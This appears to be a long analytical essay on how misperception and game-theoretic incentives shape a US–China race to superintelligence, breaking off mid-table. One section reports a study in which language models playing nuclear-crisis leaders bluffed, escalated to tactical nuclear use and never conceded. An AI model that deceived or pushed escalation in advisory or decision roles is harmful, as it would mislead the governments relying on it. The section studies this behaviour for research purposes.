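Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. It holds that people judge results as gains or losses relative to a reference point, usually what they have now or think they ought to have. They dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. They also tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and to accept them when they expect to lose.

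Kahneman and Tversky found in one experiment that 80 per cent of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. When they turned the gains into losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. The gamble averages a gain of 3,200 in the first version and a loss of 3,200 in the second, so most people chose the option with the worse average both times.

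American leaders have grown used to being ahead in AI, so they may experience parity with China as a loss even if it would leave the United States safe. They might then accept a risk of war or loss of control that they would have refused if the two countries had always been level. Chinese leaders may compare China's position with the one they think it should hold, in which case they already see themselves as losing. Each government would be gambling to reach its own reference point, and they can't both succeed.

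Prospect theory predicts less than this example suggests. Most of the experiments involve individuals and small or imaginary sums, while governments decide in groups, with staff who are supposed to catch such mistakes. Scholars who apply the theory to foreign policy often infer a leader's reference point from the very choice they want to explain. Dislike of losses can also favour restraint. A government content with its present security has a lot to lose from a technology it might not be able to control, and the theory gives no special reason to expect it to gamble.

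### Overconfidence

In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson and colleagues had volunteers play a simulated conflict. The players tended to overrate their chances of success, and those who overrated them most were the most likely to attack.

In a race for ASI, a government can be overconfident about finishing first, keeping its lead, and controlling the system it builds. Overconfidence about control may matter most. In the previous section's example, a government that saw a 30 per cent risk of losing control needed about a 52 per cent chance of success to make a bid for dominance worthwhile. If the true risk is 30 per cent but its engineers persuade it that the risk is only 5 per cent, it will think it needs only about a 23 per cent chance. A government with a 40 per cent chance of success would then make the bid when it should not, even if it had judged its rival correctly.

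A leading government might also be so sure of its advantage that it sees no need to hurry, and a nuclear power might be so sure of its deterrent that it ignores AI. If Fearon is right about how hard it is to disarm a nuclear state, the nuclear power's policy would be correct even though it had given the question little thought.

### Who gains from an exaggerated threat?

Jervis and the psychologists explain errors that nobody intends. Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) explains why some errors last. A small group may benefit greatly from an aggressive policy while taxpayers and conscripts share the burden. The group has a strong reason to argue that the country can be secure only by expanding, and its members often know more about the subject than anyone who might contradict them. They often claim that conquest is easy, that threats make other states back down, and that one small defeat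 will lead to a string of others.

Several such groups can also trade favours, which makes the result worse than any of them wanted. In Snyder's account of Germany before 1914, heavy industry wanted a large navy, the landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain, and the army wanted plans for a rapid offensive. Each got its way in return for supporting the others. The navy antagonised Britain and the tariffs antagonised Russia, so Germany made more enemies than it would have with any one of these policies. The groups also repeated their arguments for so long that many of their own members, and the leaders who followed, came to believe them.

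### The belief in the offensive before 1914

Jervis points out that leaders in 1914 thought attack was much easier than it was. His point does not explain why they thought so despite evidence to the contrary. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, European observers watched machine guns and entrenched infantry inflict terrible losses on attackers. But because the Japanese had attacked and won the war, many observers concluded that troops with enough spirit could still get through.

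Jack Snyder, in *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), and Van Evera, in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), traced part of the misjudgment to the armies themselves. An army that plans to attack can ask for more money and men, and it can promise a decisive victory instead of a costly draw. It also controls when and where the fighting starts, which makes planning easier. French officers also wanted to protect their long-serving professional army from its political critics. An offensive strategy required that army, while a defensive one could have relied largely on reservists. Civilian leaders seldom knew enough to challenge the armies' arguments.

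The German war plan shows how such a belief could turn a crisis into a war. The army intended to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could deploy its full strength, and needed to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège almost at once. When Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914, every further day of diplomacy seemed to endanger the timetable. German generals also feared that Russia would be too strong to defeat within a few years, which made them prefer to fight sooner. The French attacked too, and roughly 27,000 of their soldiers were killed on 22 August alone. By the end of the year the western front had settled into trenches, and it moved little until 1918.

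Some historians doubt that the generals were deceived. The political scientist Keir Lieber drew on newer archival work to argue in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007) that German military leaders expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1906, had warned the Kaiser that a war with France would be a long and exhausting struggle between whole peoples. If Lieber is right, Germany's decision is better evidence for offensive realism than for misperception, because its leaders understood the risk and accepted it to gain dominance. His argument does less to account for the French army, whose doctrine failed as soon as it met German machine guns.

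The belief that the first state to build ASI will win everything shares some features with the generals' belief in 1914 that attackers had the advantage. It makes speed look vital, it is strongest among people whose work it makes important, and outsiders find it hard to check. But the generals had recent wars to learn from and misread them. Nobody has fought a war with ASI, so a government that misjudges its effects has no past war to check against.

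After 1918 many leaders made the opposite mistake. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder argued in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990) that the trenches had persuaded the British, French and Soviet governments that defence was easy. Each therefore felt able to leave others to resist Germany, and in 1940 France fell in six weeks.

### AI companies as an interested party

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the American technology industry to Jack Snyder's interest groups, since both have privileged information and a stake in competitive policies. It draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim examine technology companies and their leaders as power brokers in the rivalry between the United States and China. Rendall and his co-authors cite it for the claims that much of the lobbying for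 a race comes from the industry, and that racing would hinder joint research on AI safety and encourage secrecy.

Companies' public statements give the claim some support. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American ones could not. In an August 2026 essay, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the need to speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals. Both companies were asking for things that would help them anyway, and citing the Chinese threat made their requests sound like matters of national security.

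A company that profits from a warning may still be right, and some executives probably believe what they say. Companies' public statements also cannot show that their lobbying changed what the government did. That would require finding officials who would have chosen a different policy without the lobbying. Officials who already wanted to compete with China may simply have welcomed the companies' support.

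The companies don't all want the same thing. Nvidia makes money by selling chips to Chinese customers, so it has argued for looser export controls and has good reason to play down the danger. Amodei and Altman have both supported pacing frontier development. These differences are compatible with Snyder's theory, since he thinks democracies make fewer such mistakes partly because groups with competing interests expose one another's exaggerations. But if only a few companies know how capable their systems are, their competitors and the press are poorly placed to correct them. If the theory is right, there should be less exaggeration once independent evaluators can examine the systems, and researchers could check whether that happens.

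### Threats to humanity and threats to the nation

A government may see a danger clearly and still not treat it as its own problem. Political scientists call it "securitisation" when leaders present something as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures, and "macrosecuritisation" when they do so on behalf of all humanity. In his 2023 dissertation, whose abstract appears in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears asked why states have repeatedly failed to take such measures against dangers to humankind. He found that the outcome depends mainly on the great powers, because no world authority can speak or act for humanity. A common danger gets an extraordinary response when the great powers agree about it, but tends not to when they are rivals.

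This is discouraging for AI, because a race weakens the agreement that a common response requires. *Against Aschenbrenner* uses Sears's work to argue that Aschenbrenner's essays could help create the dangerous rivalry they describe, if enough officials accept his account of AI as a matter of national survival and act on it. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyses 25 statements by government agencies, scientific and technical organisations, and the media. Some name adversaries and justify extraordinary measures, while others describe risks that ordinary regulation could prevent. The study finds a tension between treating AI as a national threat and treating it as a threat to everyone. A sample of 25 statements can show that both views are in use, but it can't show which one influences governments.

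In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) study nuclear weapons and climate change and find the existing explanations for these failures scattered and ad hoc. They look instead at what warnings of existential danger imply about time, since calling a danger existential implies that humanity's future might end.

Rendall builds on Sears by also considering timing. In *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 journal article, he traces the problem to the first years of the atomic bomb. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, but Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people accepted how dangerous the weapons were, states had organised their security around them and could not easily give them up.

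Rendall also thinks that governments neglect dangers that are catastrophic but unlikely in any one year. If a danger had a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year, for example, a leader who served five years would face a risk of about 5 per cent, and might reasonably hope to leave it to a successor. Over a century the risk would be about 63 per cent. He points to surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed far off, and they thought they could do nothing about it.

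This may not be misjudgement. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, blamed psychological biases, but he later pointed out that nuclear deterrence might be a good gamble for people now alive, because much of the harm would fall on other countries and later generations. A government that makes this choice may have reasoned well about its own interests and ignored everyone else's. Better information would correct a bias but do little to change the choice of a government that knows the harm and is content for others to suffer it.

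Rendall says only that his argument may apply to AI. He doubts that the alignment problem will be solved all at once, or that it will stay solved. If he is right, each new system might look only a little riskier than the last, and each government might decide to take one more step. Nuclear weapons remain dangerous for as long as states keep them, but many people expect the danger from superintelligence to come during a single transition, after which a world that had solved the alignment problem would be safe. If superintelligence arrives soon and all at once, today's leaders and their own citizens would bear the risk, and the leaders would have less excuse for treating it as somebody else's concern.

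Defence ministries exist to deal with a rival's weapons, but nobody has a comparable responsibility for a danger to all countries at once. In a race to build ASI, a government may therefore take full account of the danger of its rival getting there first but underestimate the danger of losing control of its own system.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

If leaders' reasoning matters as much as their circumstances, different decision-makers in the same position should behave differently. Historians can't rerun a crisis with different leaders, but Payne (2026) did something similar in *AI Arms and Influence* by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One power had better technology and 1,944 warheads, and the other had a larger army and 347 warheads.

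Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an action and separately chose the one it would take, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made a chosen action more extreme.

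In a scenario about a threatened alliance, the results varied greatly with the players.

| Players | Most extreme level reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and itself | Nuclear alerts and posturing | 40 turns |

Payne concludes that the actor's identity mattered more than material conditions, but the same model could also behave very differently across scenarios. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. It escalated much further under a deadline, as prospect theory would predict for a player facing certain defeat. Its opponents had come to expect restraint. In one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats and predicted a conventional attack, just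 before GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

All this is weak evidence about governments. There were only twenty-one games, the table compares single games, and accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the matches. A language model has learned from human writing about strategy, but it has no voters, no generals to overrule it and no family in the target area. None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing badly, whereas real governments sometimes concede. Payne also cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

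Under the game's rules, the side that escalated further in each turn generally gained territory, and territory decided the winner. A restrained player was therefore likely to lose whatever its opponent believed, so Payne has little basis for saying that GPT-5.2's defeats confirm Mearsheimer's warning about restraint. His challenge to Waltz is also less direct than he suggests, because Waltz never claimed that two states with the same capabilities would choose the same policy.

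The findings would matter much more if governments began to rely on such systems. Payne notes that armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support, and he expects it to play a larger part in judging whether a crisis will escalate. Two governments in the same position might then receive opposite advice because they had bought different models. A model that had recommended restraint for years might also change its advice if told that a rival would finish an ASI in six months. Anyone relying on such a model would have to test that exact model under that kind of deadline, since newer models may behave quite differently from the three Payne studied.

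### No fixed direction

Misjudgement can push states away from conflict as well as towards it. Most writers on misperception study wars, so their examples are mainly of leaders who were too fearful or too bold. Crises that leaders avoided because they underestimated what they could gain attract less attention. The AI case contains both kinds of error. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that disbelief in superintelligence makes a preventive war less likely, but may also lead states to underestimate the danger of losing control.

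Two errors can also cancel out. A government might overestimate its rival's hostility and underestimate how powerful ASI would be. It then fears its rival too much but has no reason to race for ASI. If someone convinces it that ASI would be decisive without correcting its view of the rival, its beliefs become more accurate (assuming ASI really would be decisive), but a needless race becomes more likely. The order in which a government learns things may therefore matter as much as how much it eventually knows.

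In the trust dilemma, unfounded trust can be as self-fulfilling as unfounded suspicion. If A trusts B more than its evidence warrants, A holds back, and B may see this and hold back too. If both want only to be safe, A's mistake leaves them safer than if A had read the evidence carefully. But if B wants dominance, the same mistake would be a disaster for A.

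## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

If two governments want mainly to be safe and reason well enough to act on that wish, whether both can hold back depends on which game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even if it knew the other would not. In a trust dilemma, each would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to ASI is a trust dilemma. The model in Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) can produce either game, despite the paper's title, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The two papers actually differ over what happens if both sides hold back and how bad it is to come second.

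### If one country is certain to build AGI

In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country will build AGI, and it receives *A*. The other receives *B*, which is smaller but positive because that country can adopt the technology once it exists. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to build AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country builds it with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, war or an uncontrolled system. Both countries have the same information and agree on these values.

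A country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to the baseline** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Against a rival that keeps to the baseline, accelerating brings a better chance of being first, worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), but it costs *c*. A country will therefore accelerate if

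(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If this holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with payoffs in the same order as those of a trust dilemma.

If *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.2, for example, accelerating alone brings an extra 1.8 before costs.

| Outcome for one country | If *c* = 1 | If *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 7 | 7 |
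| It accelerates alone | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Both accelerate | 6 | 4 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 4.2 | 2.2 |

When the cost is 1, a country gains by accelerating no matter what its rival does, but when the cost is 3, it does better to match its rival. The payoffs then make keeping to the baseline worthwhile only if the chance that the rival does the same exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*, which here is 1.8/3, or 60 per cent.

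Accelerating is the best response to an accelerating rival in both columns, because one reckless country is enough to cause the full harm to both and a second adds nothing. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that later work could change. In reality, a second reckless project would probably add to the danger. If it added more than 1.8 to the harm in this example, a country would do better to stay careful even while its rival raced.

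The countries in the model also choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. In each round, with probability *p*, neither succeeds and both collect a return from ordinary progress in AI. Repetition makes punishment possible, since a country can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating in every later round.

When *c* is 1, the contest would be a prisoner's dilemma if the countries chose only once. Suppose each round without AGI gives each country 1 if both keep to the baseline and 0.8 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 1.2. If *p* is 0.9, the contest lasts ten rounds on average. Keeping to the baseline throughout is worth 16, while accelerating and then facing punishment is worth about 13.7, so neither country cheats. If *p* is only 0.2, the contest will probably end in the first round. Keeping to the baseline is then worth about 7.3 and cheating about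 7.7, so cheating is the better choice, because there may be no later round in which to punish it. By this reasoning, cooperation is easiest while AGI still looks distant, when governments feel least need for it. Punishment also requires each side to notice that the other has accelerated.

### If neither country has to build ASI

Katzke and Futerman give states a different choice. A state can refrain from building ASI altogether, and if both refrain, neither comes second. They treat being at a rival's mercy and human extinction as equally bad, since a state that wants to survive fails either way. Their table of payoffs reads:

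| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman define a trust dilemma as a game in which a player does better to defect if the other defects. Their payoff table fits this definition if it is read as giving each state 10 when both hold back and 1 when both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Under the usual convention, the first number in each cell belongs to the player who chooses the row, which would give the 2 to the state that holds back and the 0 to the one that races. Holding back would then be best whatever the rival did, since it would bring 10 instead of 0 if the rival held back and 2 instead of 1 if the rival raced, and there would be no dilemma.

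Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. The expected payoff is 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + 1(1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is therefore better if *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so a government could do best to hold back even if it thinks its rival will very likely race.

This is why Katzke and Futerman believe verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. They argue that the trust a state needs falls as mutual restraint becomes more valuable compared with a mutual race. With these numbers, the required trust does fall if we raise only the value of mutual restraint.

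| Value of mutual restraint | Chance of the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 11 per cent |
| 5 | above 25 per cent |
| 3 | above 50 per cent |
| 2.5 | above 67 per cent |
| 2 or less | no chance is high enough |

The paper says its analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. The race would still be a trust dilemma, but a government would need much more confidence that its rival would hold back. If mutual restraint had a value of 3, the government would have to think the odds of that were better than even, which is a lot to expect when the two states spy on each other and plan for war.

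The required trust also depends on how much worse it is to be left behind than to race. In their table the difference is only one point, because they think a race would probably end in disaster anyway. An advocate of racing might accept that mutual restraint is best but think a race between equals is survivable. Suppose a mutual race is worth 5 and racing alone is worth 6, while the other payoffs stay the same. Holding back then makes sense only if the rival is more than 5/9 (about 56 per cent) likely to do the same. Much of the argument over trust is therefore about how dangerous a mutual race would be.

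Katzke and Futerman go too far when they suggest that two states might need only to show each other that they are rational. Two rational states can still race, because racing is the best choice for a state that expects its rival to race. To avoid a race, each has to know that the other is rational and expects restraint.

Promises do little to provide this assurance. A leader who breaks a public promise not to build ASI may be embarrassed, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to the state's survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions that AGI itself might help countries make binding commitments, but a country that needed AGI to make its promise believable would have to go through much of the race first.

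### Comparing the chances of disaster

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States decides to build ASI, accepting a 10 per cent chance of losing control to avoid a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead. The example leaves out war, the danger their argument relies on most. Suppose that building also carries a 12 per cent risk of a war as disastrous as defeat. If the chance of keeping control is still 90 per cent when war is avoided, the project succeeds with probability 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792 and fails 20.8 per cent of the time. Holding back, with its 20 per cent risk, is then slightly safer, as it is whenever the risk of war exceeds about 11 per cent.

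The 12 per cent figure is only an illustration, and many researchers who have studied preventive war over AI would consider it too high. It also covers only a war that the United States would regard as no better than defeat, so a cyberattack that set its data centres back by a year would not count. Still, the example shows that a moderate risk of war can reverse the decision even when the risk of losing control alone would not.

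The example also assumes that China has a 20 per cent chance of building ASI whatever the United States does short of building its own. If American restraint made China feel safer and lowered that chance to 8 per cent, the United States should hold back even if building added no risk of war. If China instead used the opportunity to catch up and the chance rose to 40 per cent, the United States should build despite the added risk of war. A government therefore has to judge how its rival would respond as well as how dangerous the technology is.

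### Why the two models disagree

| | Abraham and colleagues | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|
| **What states choose** | How fast to develop AGI | Whether to build ASI |
| **If both hold back** | One still builds AGI, at lower risk | Neither builds ASI |
| **What coming second means** | A smaller benefit | A disaster as bad as extinction |
| **Which game results** | Either, depending on the cost of accelerating | Trust dilemma |

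Suppose we keep the structure of the RAND model but make second place a disaster, so that *A* is 10, *B* is 0 and *x* is still 0.2. If both countries stay at the baseline, each has an even chance of total defeat, so staying there is worth only 5. Accelerating alone is worth 8 − *c*, so a country would stay at the baseline only if the cost, *c*, were above 3.

Suppose instead that both countries can refrain from building anything, and that each then keeps the full 10. A country that races alone and is sure to finish first gets 10 − *c*, so restraint is better if racing has any cost. Fear of defeat drives a state to race when one side has to come second, but it gives the state no reason to break a working agreement under which neither side does.

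This makes it vital to know whether states can stop short of ASI. Both models could be right if they describe different technologies. Companies are already trying to build AGI for profit, and governments expect to benefit from it, so it is fair to describe AGI development as a contest over pace. If ASI required a separate and visible project, states could agree not to start one, as Katzke and Futerman propose. But if AGI turned into ASI within months with no clear boundary, a promise to stop at AGI would mean little, and the contest over AGI would also decide who got ASI.

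### How motives change the game

Neither model includes a state's motives as a separate variable, but an example can show what difference they make. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10, victory *V* and disaster 0. A state that races alone meets disaster with probability *d* and otherwise wins, so its expected payoff is (1 − *d*)*V*. If its rival holds back, the state is tempted to race only if this payoff is more than 10.

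| Probability of disaster | Racing alone if *V* = 10 | Racing alone if *V* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 10.8 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 8.4 |

The state with a *V* of 10 values victory only for the safety it brings, and mutual restraint gives it just as much, so it has no reason to run even a 10 per cent risk. The state with a *V* of 12 also wants the status, wealth or influence that dominance would bring, so at that risk it would race against a rival that posed no threat. At a 30 per cent risk neither state would race against such a rival; a state would have to value victory at more than about 14.3 to do so. A hegemonic motive therefore does not guarantee a prisoner's dilemma, because a large enough danger can deter an ambitious state that still values its survival.

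One ambitious state is enough to cause a race. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent, and one state has a *V* of 10 and the other 12. The state with the higher *V* will race whatever its rival does. If its rival knows this, and being left behind is worse than a mutual race, the rival will race too, even though it would have preferred an agreement.

A security seeker may also have a *V* above 10 if it doubts that peace will last. Suppose it values the permanent safety that victory would bring at 10, but thinks mutual restraint has only an 80 per cent chance of lasting and would otherwise end in its destruction. Restraint is then worth 8. Rescaling so that restraint is worth 10, as it is for the other states, makes victory worth 12.5. At a 10 per cent risk, racing alone is worth 11.25, so this state also races. As in Mearsheimer's offensive realism, a state that wants only safety has payoffs like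 those of a state that wants dominance.

The two states would respond differently to reassurance. If better inspections persuaded the frightened state that restraint had a 95 per cent chance of lasting, it would value victory at only about 10.5 on the same scale and racing alone at about 9.5, so it would no longer be tempted to race alone. The state that wants status would still value victory at 12, because it never doubted that restraint would last. A treaty that makes each side safer can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma between two fearful states into a trust dilemma, but an ambitious state would need something more, such as a share of the prestige or a greater fear of disaster.

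### Cheating on an agreement

In *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply similar reasoning to an agreement already in force. The guarantees would come from a secure processor attached to an AI chip, which could prove to a foreign government how the chip's owner had used it, or block forbidden uses.

In their model, an agreement that both sides keep is worth 1 to each. If one side cheats and the other finds out, the agreement collapses into an open race. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *P*. If it does not, the cheat wins with probability *w* and receives *U*, the value of victory. Defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither side gains by cheating if

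*U*(1 − *P*)*w* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie take *U* to be at most 1.5 and *P* to be at least 0.1. At those limits, the agreement is stable if *w* is below about 0.74, so a state would need roughly three-to-one odds of winning before it cheated. They think inspectors could often find cheating early enough to keep the odds lower than that. If inspectors found it very quickly, the cheater would have almost no head start and *w* would be close to one half.

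The value of 1.5 for *U* is a compromise between two kinds of state. One kind is almost indifferent to gains beyond what it already has, so its *U* is near 1. The other values each additional piece of territory or wealth as much as the last, and Aarne and Petrie put its *U* between 2 and 10. This is close to the difference between a security seeker and a state with a hegemonic motive, and whether their condition holds depends heavily on which kind of state is competing.

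| Value of victory, *U* | Cheating pays if *w* is above (*P* = 0.1) | Cheating pays if *w* is above (*P* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | never | never |
| 1.5 | 74 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 2 | 56 per cent | 71 per cent |
| 5 | 22 per cent | 29 per cent |

No inspection system could hold a state with a *U* of 5 to the agreement at these levels of risk, because a 50 percent chance of winning would be enough to tempt the state to cheat even if its rival found out at once.

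Aarne and Petrie add that a high enough risk of catastrophe makes the agreement stable however likely a cheating state is to win. They give the cut-off as *P* > 1/*U*, but the condition above implies *P* > 1 − 1/*U*. For a *U* of 1.5, the required risk is then one third rather than two thirds, so agreements are easier to sustain than their formula suggests. They concede that any such cut-off is unrealistic, because a state certain to win could slow down and use some of its lead to improve safety. Aschenbrenner proposes this, but it works only if the lead is secure.

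Their most important concession is that states would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. If so, the models that value both outcomes at 0 omit an important difference. Suppose defeat is worth half as much as the agreement. With the same *U* of 1.5 and *P* of 0.1, cheating is then the better choice if *w* is above 61 per cent instead of 74, because a state that cheats and loses the race still keeps something.

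But if defeat is tolerable, a state also has less to fear from a rival that cheats. In Katzke and Futerman's table, raising the victim's payoff from 0 to 0.5 lowers the trust needed for restraint from 11 per cent to about 6 per cent. The drop would be a little smaller if losing a mutual race were also made less bad. The objection therefore increases the temptation to cheat but also reduces the fear of being cheated, and which effect is stronger depends on how dangerous the race is.

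Neither game fits if a state would rather lose than join a race that would probably kill everyone. Arthur Compton, the physicist who worried about igniting the atmosphere, held that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Suppose victory is worth 12, mutual restraint 10 and defeat 4, and that the risk of extinction is 10 per cent if one side races and 60 per cent if both do. Racing alone is then worth 10.8, being left behind 3.6 and a mutual race 3.2, so each side wants to race only if the other does not. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other until one swerves. The danger is that each side tries to convince the other that it will never give way, and both may succeed.

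Abraham and colleagues consider the game of chicken unrealistic for AGI. In their model, a second racer does not increase the danger, so a country has no reason to stay out of a race its rival has started. If a second racer makes catastrophe much more likely, their reason for dismissing chicken no longer applies.

### When one side is ahead

The models so far treat the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models a race in which one state may be ahead and catastrophe may be much worse than defeat. Each state either races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pauses, which removes the risk from its own work. A state that pauses slows down but stays in the contest, so a leader can pause and still win. The model has four possible results.

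| Name | What the leader does | What the laggard does | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both fear catastrophe so much that racing offers no gain |
| Preemption | Races | Races | Both fear the rival's victory more than catastrophe |
| Trust | Does what it expects the laggard to do | Does what it expects the leader to do | Both prefer a mutual pause but neither wants to pause alone |
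| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader expects to win anyway, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake |

A simplified version shows how bad catastrophe has to be for pausing to be the better choice. Suppose the two states are level, and a safe victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −*C*. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe victory, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If one races alone and is sure to finish first, its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better only if *C* is above about 2.3, so catastrophe has to be more than twice as bad as victory is good. If catastrophe were no worse than defeat, *C* would be 0 and racing would easily be better. Katzke and Futerman can treat the two as equally bad and still recommend restraint only because their version of restraint leaves no loser.

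Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see the cost of losing control as high. They cite open letters signed by leading researchers, and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe and controllable. This is some evidence of what voters want, but it is weaker evidence of the value that either government would put on *C* in a crisis, and no evidence of opinion in China.

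Subversion matters because it differs from both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma. The leader would pause even though its rival is racing, so it does not need assurance. The laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause. More trust would therefore not change either state's choice, and a treaty would have to make restraint more attractive to the laggard.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) also examine the laggard's choice in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of technologies whose dangers fall on everyone. The choice depends on how hostile the competitors are and how far behind the laggard is. If hostility is only moderate, or the laggard is weak, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone until it has caught up. If the competitors are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it cuts corners on safety in the hope of overtaking.

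A hypothetical example shows why hostility has this effect. Suppose a laggard has a 10 per cent chance of winning if it is careful. If it is reckless, it has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster and, if it avoids one, a 30 per cent chance of winning. Victory is worth 10 and disaster 0. If the leader is so hostile that defeat is also worth 0, the laggard's expected payoff is 1 from care and 2.4 from recklessness, so it is reckless. If the leader is less hostile and defeat is worth 5, the expected payoff is 5.5 from care and 5.2 from recklessness, so it is careful. The two cases differ only in how the leader would treat the laggard after defeat. A leader could therefore make a race safer by giving the laggard good reason to think that losing would be bearable.

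The two models differ on whether a close race is more dangerous. Roussel and colleagues find that two level rivals are the most likely to race, because cutting corners can then decide who wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the shared risk falls if a hostile laggard catches up, since it no longer needs to gamble. American export controls are meant to keep China behind in AI. They might reduce the danger if China would otherwise catch up and both sides would then race, but increase it if they left China just far enough behind to take desperate risks. The models alone can't show which is more likely.

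Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that safer technology may not make the world much safer. If competitors are avoiding the riskiest technologies, reducing those risks may encourage them to go ahead, an effect known as risk compensation. In the earlier illustration, the state with a *V* of 12 held back when the risk of disaster was 30 per cent. If researchers reduced the risk to 10 per cent, it would race, and the danger from its project would rise from nothing to 10 per cent. This is a drawback to sharing alignment solutions with a rival. But if both states are already racing at a 30 per cent risk, the same research makes everyone safer.

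A bargain can also be possible when one side is ahead. Under Aarne and Petrie's assumptions, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, from an open race, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. The laggard expects only 0.27, so it could offer the leader concessions worth 0.1 and still be far better off than in a race.

The leader can also offer the laggard something in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert material to weapons. A similar bargain over AI might give a laggard access to advanced medical or energy research if it did not try to build ASI. This would suit a laggard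 that wanted prosperity or feared being left behind, but it would be less useful to one that wanted to rule others, which might take the shared discoveries and keep trying to build ASI in secret.

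## What states know, and whether knowing more makes a race safer

A leader that shares its discoveries in return for a laggard's restraint has to know whether the laggard is keeping its promise. Most of the game models omit this problem because they give both governments the true payoffs and leave them uncertain only about each other's next move. A real government also has to estimate the payoffs, and it may get them badly wrong even if it reasons well.

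### Three kinds of information

A government deciding whether to race needs information about the technology, its rival's progress and its rival's motives. For the technology, it needs to know both ASI's military value and its dangers, and it can be right about the first and wrong about the second.

| What the government has to judge | If its estimate is too high | If its estimate is too low | If it does not know |
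|---|---|---|---|
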